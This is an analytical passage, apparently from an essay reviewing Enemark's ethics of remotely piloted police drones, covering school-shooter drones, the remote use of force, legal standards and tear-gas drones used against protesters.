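Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, describes how the system is meant to work. Drones about the size of a pizza, 39 of them in the plan for Deltona, sit in ballistic boxes in the hallways. A teacher presses an emergency button to alert pilots in a control room in Austin. The pilots use onboard cameras and detailed maps of the school, and aim to confront the attacker within 15 seconds and pass information to the police who are on their way. They can flash strobe lights, sound sirens, spray pepper gel or ram the attacker at 60 miles per hour. Blad also mentions pepper balls, but Dawn's *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026), a news-agency report from the company's headquarters,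 states that the drones fire no projectiles.

These pilots, who include competitive drone racers, work for a private company alongside former SWAT officers and emergency dispatchers. Because they are not police, they are not tele-present officers in Enemark's sense, although they would face the same decisions. The standards he applies were written for law-enforcement officials, and a state that lets a contractor use force in its schools would have to decide which rules bind the contractor and who investigates its mistakes.

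The company's main argument, as co-founder Justin Marston told Blad, is that these attacks "are all over so fast", while police usually take minutes to arrive. He compares the drones to sprinklers, which a school needs in addition to fire drills and extinguishers. Khristof Oborski, the director of tactical operations, told Dawn's reporters that the response would be graduated. If a child is walking down a corridor with a gun, the pilot would first try to persuade the child over the drone's two-way radio to put the gun down. If the attacker is already shooting people, the pilot would ram or spray the attacker immediately.

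Both parts of this plan fit the case for remote force. A pilot in Austin can talk to an armed teenager at close range without being in danger, and pepper gel gives an attacker a better chance of surviving than police bullets would. Fear can also make officers too slow to act, while a drone pilot would have no reason to hang back. At Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers, and police took 77 minutes to get close enough to kill him.

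However, the argument about the phone depended on the pilot having time to wait, and the company promises a fast response. Once an attacker is shooting, people may die while a pilot waits to be certain, so the pilot's safety gives little extra time to think. Kenneth Trump, a school-safety consultant, asks how a pilot would tell the attacker from an armed school officer or a staff member trying to help. In a post for his firm, National School Safety and Security Services, he also warns that pepper spray would spread to other people, including some with breathing problems, and that it is unclear who would be in command once police arrived with their own drones.

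Michael Dorn, another consultant, told Blad that the idea rests on false assumptions about how shootings unfold. Gunmen move quickly, and several teachers may press their buttons at once, so the pilots may not know where to send the drones. The drones can break some windows, but somebody has to open closed doors for them. Dorn and Trump think schools should put training, supervision and lockdown practice first. Florida and Georgia have each set aside about $550,000 for pilot programs, which is little for a state but could pay for a lot of training at eight schools.

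As of May 2026 nobody had used the drones in a real school shooting, and nobody seems to have done so since. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that in October the company was still describing 15 seconds as its aim. A demonstration against a mannequin can show that a pilot can fly down a corridor and hit something, but not how a pilot would pick out one person among several hundred who are running.

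A bill in Congress would have the federal government test drones for police use in similar emergencies. Representative Troy Nehls, a Texas Republican and former sheriff, introduced the Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act in May 2025. The Federal Aviation Administration would have two months from enactment to start a programme to examine training, safety and how well drones work against shooters indoors, according to McNabb (2025) in *Congress Targets Active Shooter Situations with New Deescalation Drone Bill*. The bill had seventeen cosponsors, only one of them a Democrat, and was in committee in July 2025.

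The programme's treatment of weapons is confusing. It would review "nonlethal weapons" that police could attach to a drone, yet the drones could not carry anything that existing law defines as a weapon. McNabb lists the permitted devices as sound emitters, speakers, strobe lights, cameras and targeting sensors. A trial limited to these could show whether distraction works, but not whether remote officers use force more carefully.

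### When force costs officers nothing

Danger makes officers shoot too soon, but it also gives them a reason to avoid confrontations, by waiting, calling a negotiator or letting someone suspected of a minor offense go. An armed drone would weaken both effects. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, objects to arming police drones, even with less-lethal weapons. His first objection is that using force may become too easy when officers can do it from a distance, and that they will use it too much.

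Police could use force against more people overall even if everything Enemark claims about a single encounter is true. Suppose that police now confront 100 suspects a year in standoffs and use force against 20 of them. With armed drones they might use force half as often in each standoff, but start 300 standoffs because confrontation has become safe for officers. They would then use force against 30 people. The numbers are invented, but they show why evidence that remote officers are calmer would not be enough to establish that drones reduce the total use of force.

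Critics of military drones add that distance may change how operators see their targets. Spallanzani describes the fear of a "PlayStation mentality", in which operators see people on a screen as blips and find it easier to shoot them. That would undermine the argument that less fear leads to less force, even within a single encounter, because a remote officer who was less afraid would also be less reluctant to shoot.

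A defender of the tele-present officer can answer that the necessity requirement is no easier to meet when force is safe for the police. Departments could require the same justification for every shot, review the drone's video and punish misuse. These are good rules, but departments may not follow them, since most of the New Orleans flight records are missing approvals.

The Policing Project, a research group at New York University's law school, supports a moratorium on force by police robots. It told the magazine Governing that for now "the evidence isn't there", but it does not rule out such force permanently. A moratorium would prevent trials on the street, though researchers could still learn a good deal in a simulator. They could present the scenario of the man with his hand in his jacket to two groups of officers, one facing him and one watching through a drone. They could then count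 how often each group shot him when he had a phone and how often each waited too long when he had a gun. To test Stanley's objection, they would also have to let officers choose whether to confront him at all.

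## The case against: what a remote officer cannot see, do or calm

A tele-present officer can wait before using force, but waiting helps only if the officer can tell what is going on. Enemark doubts that a drone's camera will always show enough. He also thinks sending a drone in an officer's place leaves police with too few ways to respond, and using one against a crowd could make the crowd more violent.

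### What the camera leaves out

An officer standing next to a shouting man can smell drink on him, hear what his wife is saying behind him and see whether he is shaking. The officer can also take hold of his arm and feel whether he is resisting. A remote officer gets a picture, often from above, and perhaps some sound. Enemark worries that the remote officer may misjudge how dangerous the man is and, after firing a weapon, may have only a weak sense of the harm it did.

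In a 2015 article that Enemark quotes, Jay Stanley likewise predicted that remote officers' judgement about when to use force was "more likely to be flawed".

Norwegian police found that drone images can be harder to interpret than they expected. Lundgaard (2025), in *Seeing as One?*, describes 390 hours of fieldwork with officers who used unarmed drones, most of it during and after a trial in which eighteen of them trained as pilots. The police had hoped that live video would give everyone in an operation the same understanding and reduce the need to talk over the radio, but officers sometimes interpreted the same images differently. At one protest, a commander who was new to drones needed the pilot's help to understand what was on his screen. The drone service eventually wrote a 70-page manual on how to describe what a pilot sees.

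The drones also prevented mistakes. After one emergency call, police feared that two groups of youths were about to fight, but the drone's pictures showed young people filming each other rapping and dancing. A drone that arrives first may therefore give police less information than an officer on the spot would have, but much more than a telephone call would. Lundgaard did not study decisions about force, so the fieldwork does not show how often a remote officer would shoot the wrong person.

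Enemark thinks police may sometimes use force despite a limited view. If the threat is moderate and there are many bystanders, he thinks they should wait until they know more. If the camera shows someone trying to kill people, and nobody else is close to the attacker, they may act on the picture they have, as in his example of the sniper. This is sensible when the officer knows the picture is poor, but it helps less when the picture looks clear and leaves out something important, such as a hostage lying behind a sofa.

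Distance might also change how officers feel about their work. Enemark mentions a worry that remote police could become less sensitive to the public's concerns and lose the sense that they are there to "serve and protect". Van der Maarel (2025) found in *‘Drones for good’*, an ethnographic study of the Dutch national police drone team, that officers felt physically remote from what they saw as "real" operations and emotionally remote from the core values of their profession. Van der Maarel calls this "moral tele-policing". The officers were still strongly committed to those values, and felt that their drones did good by making the public safer.

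The Dutch study gives the worry some support, since the officers noticed a moral distance. But they remained committed, which counts against the idea that distance makes police indifferent. Their drones were unarmed, so the study cannot show whether officers who feel this distance would use force differently.

### "A reasonable officer on the scene"

In the United States, a remote officer might also have a legal problem. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable seizures. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that courts hearing complaints of excessive police force under the amendment must judge the force "from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene" and allow for the "split-second judgments" that officers make in tense and uncertain situations.

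Enemark cites a 2014 article by Eric Brumfield for a strict reading under which officers at a control desk are not on the scene and so cannot defend their use of force as reasonable. They could then be liable for a shot that a colleague standing beside the suspect could lawfully have fired.

This reading relies heavily on the words "on the scene". The Court was contrasting the officer's view at the time with "the 20/20 vision of hindsight", and in 1989 it had little reason to consider remote officers. A later court could ask what a reasonable officer would have done with the drone's pictures. Even then, a remote officer might find it harder to claim the allowance for split-second judgments, because someone who is in no danger can often take longer to decide.

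Enemark separately asks the moral question of whether a remote officer could judge well enough that force was necessary and proportionate, regardless of how a court would later rule. An officer might have a legal defence without having judged well, or the reverse. The facts of *Graham* show that being at the scene doesn't guarantee good judgement. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, hurried out of a shop because he was having an insulin reaction. The police who stopped him thought he was drunk and handcuffed him, and he was left with a broken foot.

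### Force without hands

Police are supposed to have a range of responses, from persuasion to firearms, so that they can choose the mildest one that will work. Enemark calls this differentiated force. The techniques police use most rely on the officer's body, such as pushing someone back with a flat hand or holding someone's arm behind their back. A drone cannot do either, or use a baton, shield or handcuffs. The operator's mildest physical options are weapons that work at a distance, such as tasers, rubber bullets and chemical sprays.

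Suppose a drunk man outside a bar keeps shoving another man towards the road. An officer on the spot could step between them and take the drunk man by the elbow. An officer operating a taser drone remotely can tell him to stop, but if he ignores the warning, the officer has to shock him or let him carry on. The shock might be more force than the situation calls for, and doing nothing might get the other man run over. Enemark worries that police will be tempted to use force "as they can (rather than as they should)". He regards this as a failure of precaution, because whoever sent only a drone took away the milder options.

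Accepting a surrender is also difficult for a remote officer. The officer can stop firing and order a suspect to lie on the ground, but nobody is there to arrest him. If the suspect gets up before colleagues arrive, the officer must again choose between warning him and using a weapon.

Enemark applies these points to two extreme cases, a hostage-taker surrounded by hostages and a suspected suicide bomber in a crowd. In both, a weapon fired from a drone could hit innocent people. He thinks an officer on the spot could better judge whether force was needed at all. That officer could negotiate with the hostage-taker and accept a surrender immediately. With the bomber, the officer could watch the person's behaviour closely and, if necessary, bring a gun to point-blank range less conspicuously than a drone could. Enemark concludes that officers "need to be present (and thus at risk)".

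His argument about the hostage-taker is only partly convincing. Negotiators often work by telephone, and they could also talk through a drone with a loudspeaker and a microphone. But the police cannot remotely take the hostage-taker into custody when he gives up.

The bomber is a harder case, because Enemark is asking officers to stand where the bomb would kill them. He has a reason to want them close, since police may have to kill a bomber instantly to prevent an explosion. In a note he quotes John Stevens, a former head of London's Metropolitan Police, whom the BBC reported on 24 July 2005 as saying that the only way was to "destroy his brain instantly, utterly". Two days before that report, London officers had shot Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, in the head at close range on an Underground train because they mistook him for a bomber. Being close to him did not prevent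 the mistake, though a drone might not have helped them to identify him either.

This conclusion seems to conflict with chapter 6 of *Moralities of Drone Violence*, where Enemark would let an AI time a drone's shot in the same two cases. The two passages are consistent if officers at the scene decide that someone must be shot and the drone only fires.

The objection is strong when a drone replaces officers and much weaker when it supports officers who are already there. If police have surrounded a bank, they can still negotiate, accept a surrender and use handcuffs, and the drone gives them one more option. But those officers are in danger, and they may shoot because they are afraid. Police therefore cannot have both the full safety of distance and the full range of responses.

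The objection also matters less when the threat is extreme, because nobody would try to stop a gunman by holding his arm while he is firing at children. A drone's inability to physically restrain people matters most in everyday encounters like the one outside the bar.

### Tear gas from above

Crowd control is one of the uses of armed drones that Enemark finds hardest to justify. Tear gas can make a crowd panic and stampede however police deliver it. If they drop it from a drone, people may also doubt that it is necessary, since there may be no officers nearby who need protection. The gas affects everyone it reaches, so releasing it from high up may be, or seem, excessive. Enemark adds that a crowd might feel "outrage and despair at being unable to 'fight back'", and so become more violent.

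If a mob is trying to set fire to an occupied building, the danger to the people inside could make force necessary even when no officer is physically present. That reason does not apply to a crowd that is merely refusing to go home.

Enemark found little help in UN guidance. A 2016 report by two special rapporteurs urged "great caution" with remote-controlled weapons at public assemblies but did not say what caution would involve. Guidance from the UN's human rights office in 2020 said that states should authorise such weapons only if they can ensure that their use complies with international human rights law, without explaining how the use of a drone could comply. Enemark suggests starting with precaution, by asking before an operation whether the drones are likely to calm the crowd or provoke it.

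Enemark could have tested his prediction about crowds against a real case. His 2021 statement, repeated in the book, that there had been "no reports" of such use by police was wrong. Israel's Border Police had dropped tear gas from a drone on Palestinian protesters at the Gaza border in March 2018, according to Ynetnews' *New drone technology drops tear gas on Gaza protesters*. A police spokesman confirmed this to AFP and said the aim was to keep protesters away from the border. AFP's correspondent saw about ten canisters fall 10 to 20 metres, injuring a number of people. The force's deputy commissioner had announced the plan on television the week before, as Winer (2018) reported in *Israel to Deploy Tear Gas Drones Against Gaza Border Protests*.

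Enemark's sentence covers police "anywhere in the world", which includes the Border Police. One could argue that this was not ordinary policing, since the Israeli army was at the border too, and an army officer told Janes about the army's own tear gas drone, the "Sea of Tears". But by the time the book came out, there was also a clear domestic case. *The Gaza Strip and Israel*, a case study by the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations and Physicians for Human Rights, reports that in January 2022 Israeli police used tear gas drones against Israeli citizens at a protest by Bedouin in the Negev desert. Enemark's mistake does not damage his reasoning, but it means he missed relevant evidence.

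Some of that evidence supports him. In Gaza, protesters cursed the drone, and DroneDJ, a trade site, reported that they turned to catapults and slingshots in response. In April and May 2022, Israeli police dropped gas on worshippers at the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem. The case study describes photographs of people fleeing in all directions, including children and the elderly. The human rights organisations that published it are critical of the weapon. Still, the scene is close to what Enemark feared, although gas released from the ground can also make people run.

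In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on farmers marching to Delhi to demand higher crop prices. The farmers responded by flying kites to ensnare the drones (Reuters, *Kites battle drones as farmers take on police during India protests*, 2024). The Tribune (2024) reported that they flew hundreds of kites, hoping to tangle the strings in the rotors, and that the police withdrew the drones to their own side of the state border. A seventeen-year-old who had brought down some of the drones told the People's Archive of Rural India that the farmers would "march ahead and win this battle".

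The drones had crossed into the neighbouring state of Punjab, where an official objected in writing, according to Rediff's *Farmers' stir* (2024). Enemark does not discuss how easily a remote officer can use force in a place where the local authorities have not agreed to it. Officers behind a barricade would notice if they walked into another state.

The most recent reports come from Albania, where anti-government protesters clashed with police in the capital, Tirana, on 28 November 2026. Videos on social media appear to show drones dropping tear gas grenades into the crowd, and local media counted 61 people hurt in the clashes overall, according to UNN's *В Албании силовики применили дроны для сбрасывания гранат со слезоточивым газом* (2026). There was no official confirmation at the time. Gazeta Shqip's *Teknologji izraelite për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve?* includes a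 photograph of a drone that came down, reportedly after dropping gas. One of the drone's parts carried the name of SPECRYS, an Israeli company that also supplies the launching system used in Israel.

In Gaza and India, then, drones did not calm the crowds. Protesters treated them as opponents and found ways to fight back, rather than simply despairing that they could not. A kite string in a rotor hurts nobody unless the drone falls on someone, so a crowd that attacks drones might be less dangerous than one that attacks officers. At the Indian protest, the crowd attacked both. PTI's *‘Delhi Chalo’* (2024) reported that farmers threw stones and that police on the ground also used tear gas. It is therefore hard to say how much of the anger was about the drones rather than the gas or the blocked road.

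### What bystanders think of police drones

People may react differently when the police are pursuing someone else. Dolata and Schwabe (2023), in *Moving beyond privacy and airspace safety*, describe a field trial with 52 members of the public at a Swiss police training centre in July 2021. The participants knew that police would be involved but not that there would be a robbery or a drone. While they did small tasks in a mock town square, an actor robbed a bank and ran. An unarmed drone with cameras took off within about a minute, and the first officers arrived two minutes later. The researchers ran the scenario four times with different participants, then held ten group discussions.

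All but one of the 52 participants accepted police use of drones, but they disagreed about whether the drone had made them feel safer. The researchers counted eleven positive remarks, thirteen neutral and six negative. Some participants felt reassured that somebody could see everything, while others disliked being watched by a stranger. One wished that someone had told the bystanders, "It's not because of you." All ten groups said that police drones should be recognisable as such and that their use should depend on how serious the offence was.

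Some participants felt no safer because, as one put it, "the drones can't do anything" if a criminal attacks. These people might prefer an armed drone, which could intervene. But a weapon would probably make those who were already uneasy feel worse, and not knowing whom the drone was following would become much more frightening. The trial did not test how a weapon would change people's reactions. Its participants were also paid volunteers watching police chase a robber, so their approval is weak evidence of how protesters would react to a drone overhead.

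### From "some merit" to "few circumstances"

In 2021 Enemark concluded that the idea of replacing on-scene officers with tele-present ones "has some merit", because it protects officers and might make them less hasty. He called the quality of the camera's view a "critical uncertainty". He thought using armed drones on crowds would be "difficult to reconcile with the requirements of ethical policing". Chapter 3 of the book repeats most of this argument but omits the phrase "some merit". In chapter 6 he expects "few circumstances" in which an armed drone would morally improve police violence.

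These verdicts are compatible, since an idea can have merit in a small number of cases, but the second is clearly less favourable. Enemark bases it on "the reasons discussed in Chapter 3", which are largely the reasons he gave in 2021. His claim about perception has become more confident, however. Chapter 3 describes a risk that the camera will not show enough, whereas chapter 6 states, without new evidence, that observing and judging people is easier "on the ground and up-close".

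His arguments support the firmer view when a drone replaces officers, but the strongest support comes from the options police lose. Everyday disturbances often need someone who can take hold of a person. Enemark wants officers present for hostage-takers and suicide bombers, and he thinks drones are too likely to inflame a crowd. That leaves attackers like the sniper, whom police must stop at once, and armed people who have nobody else near them. Such cases are rare, and even perfect cameras would not make them more common.

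The firmer view is harder to defend when officers are already at the scene, a situation Enemark says little about. If an armed man has barricaded himself in a house and is about to kill someone inside, officers at the door could send in a drone with a taser before going in with guns. They would still be there to arrest him if he gave up.
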